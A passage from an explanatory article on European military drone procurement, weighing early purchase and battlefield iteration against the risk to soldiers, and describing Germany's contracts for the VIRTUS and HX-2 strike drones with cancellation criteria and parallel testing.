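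The main argument for buying early is that a drone that spends years in testing may be obsolete when it arrives, and that its makers learn most from soldiers who use it. Resilience Media gives the example of Quantum Systems, a German company whose Vector reconnaissance drone had trouble with jamming and data links when it first reached Ukraine. The company admitted the faults, fixed them and became one of the more successful foreign suppliers there. A source in the British defence ministry told Resilience Media that a company with no failures probably isn't pushing innovation hard enough. Much of the support for buying early comes from investors and drone makers, who gain when governments buy sooner. But open airspace for testing is scarce in Europe, and Stark's failures in Kenya did not put anyone at the front at risk.

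Nicholas Nelson, a partner at the investment firm Archangel, disagreed, telling Resilience Media that buyers should be much less forgiving of defence companies that underperform. The publication's Ukrainian military contacts added that people can die if a new weapon works less well than the one it replaces. Improving a weapon through use therefore puts soldiers at risk rather than its maker, and the risk is highest for the units that receive the first versions.

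Germany's contracts are meant to limit that risk. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which carries the procurement office's statement, says that development, testing and preparation for service run partly in parallel. The contracts include criteria for cancelling the purchase and clauses for adopting new technology, and future users take part in the tests. This is a sensible way to buy something that changes every few months, as long as a drone can fail the tests. The Bundeswehr has not published the hit rate required for qualification, or whether the tests include jamming and hidden targets. It plans to deliver the first drones for training before the end of 2026 and to equip its armoured brigade in Lithuania from 2027.
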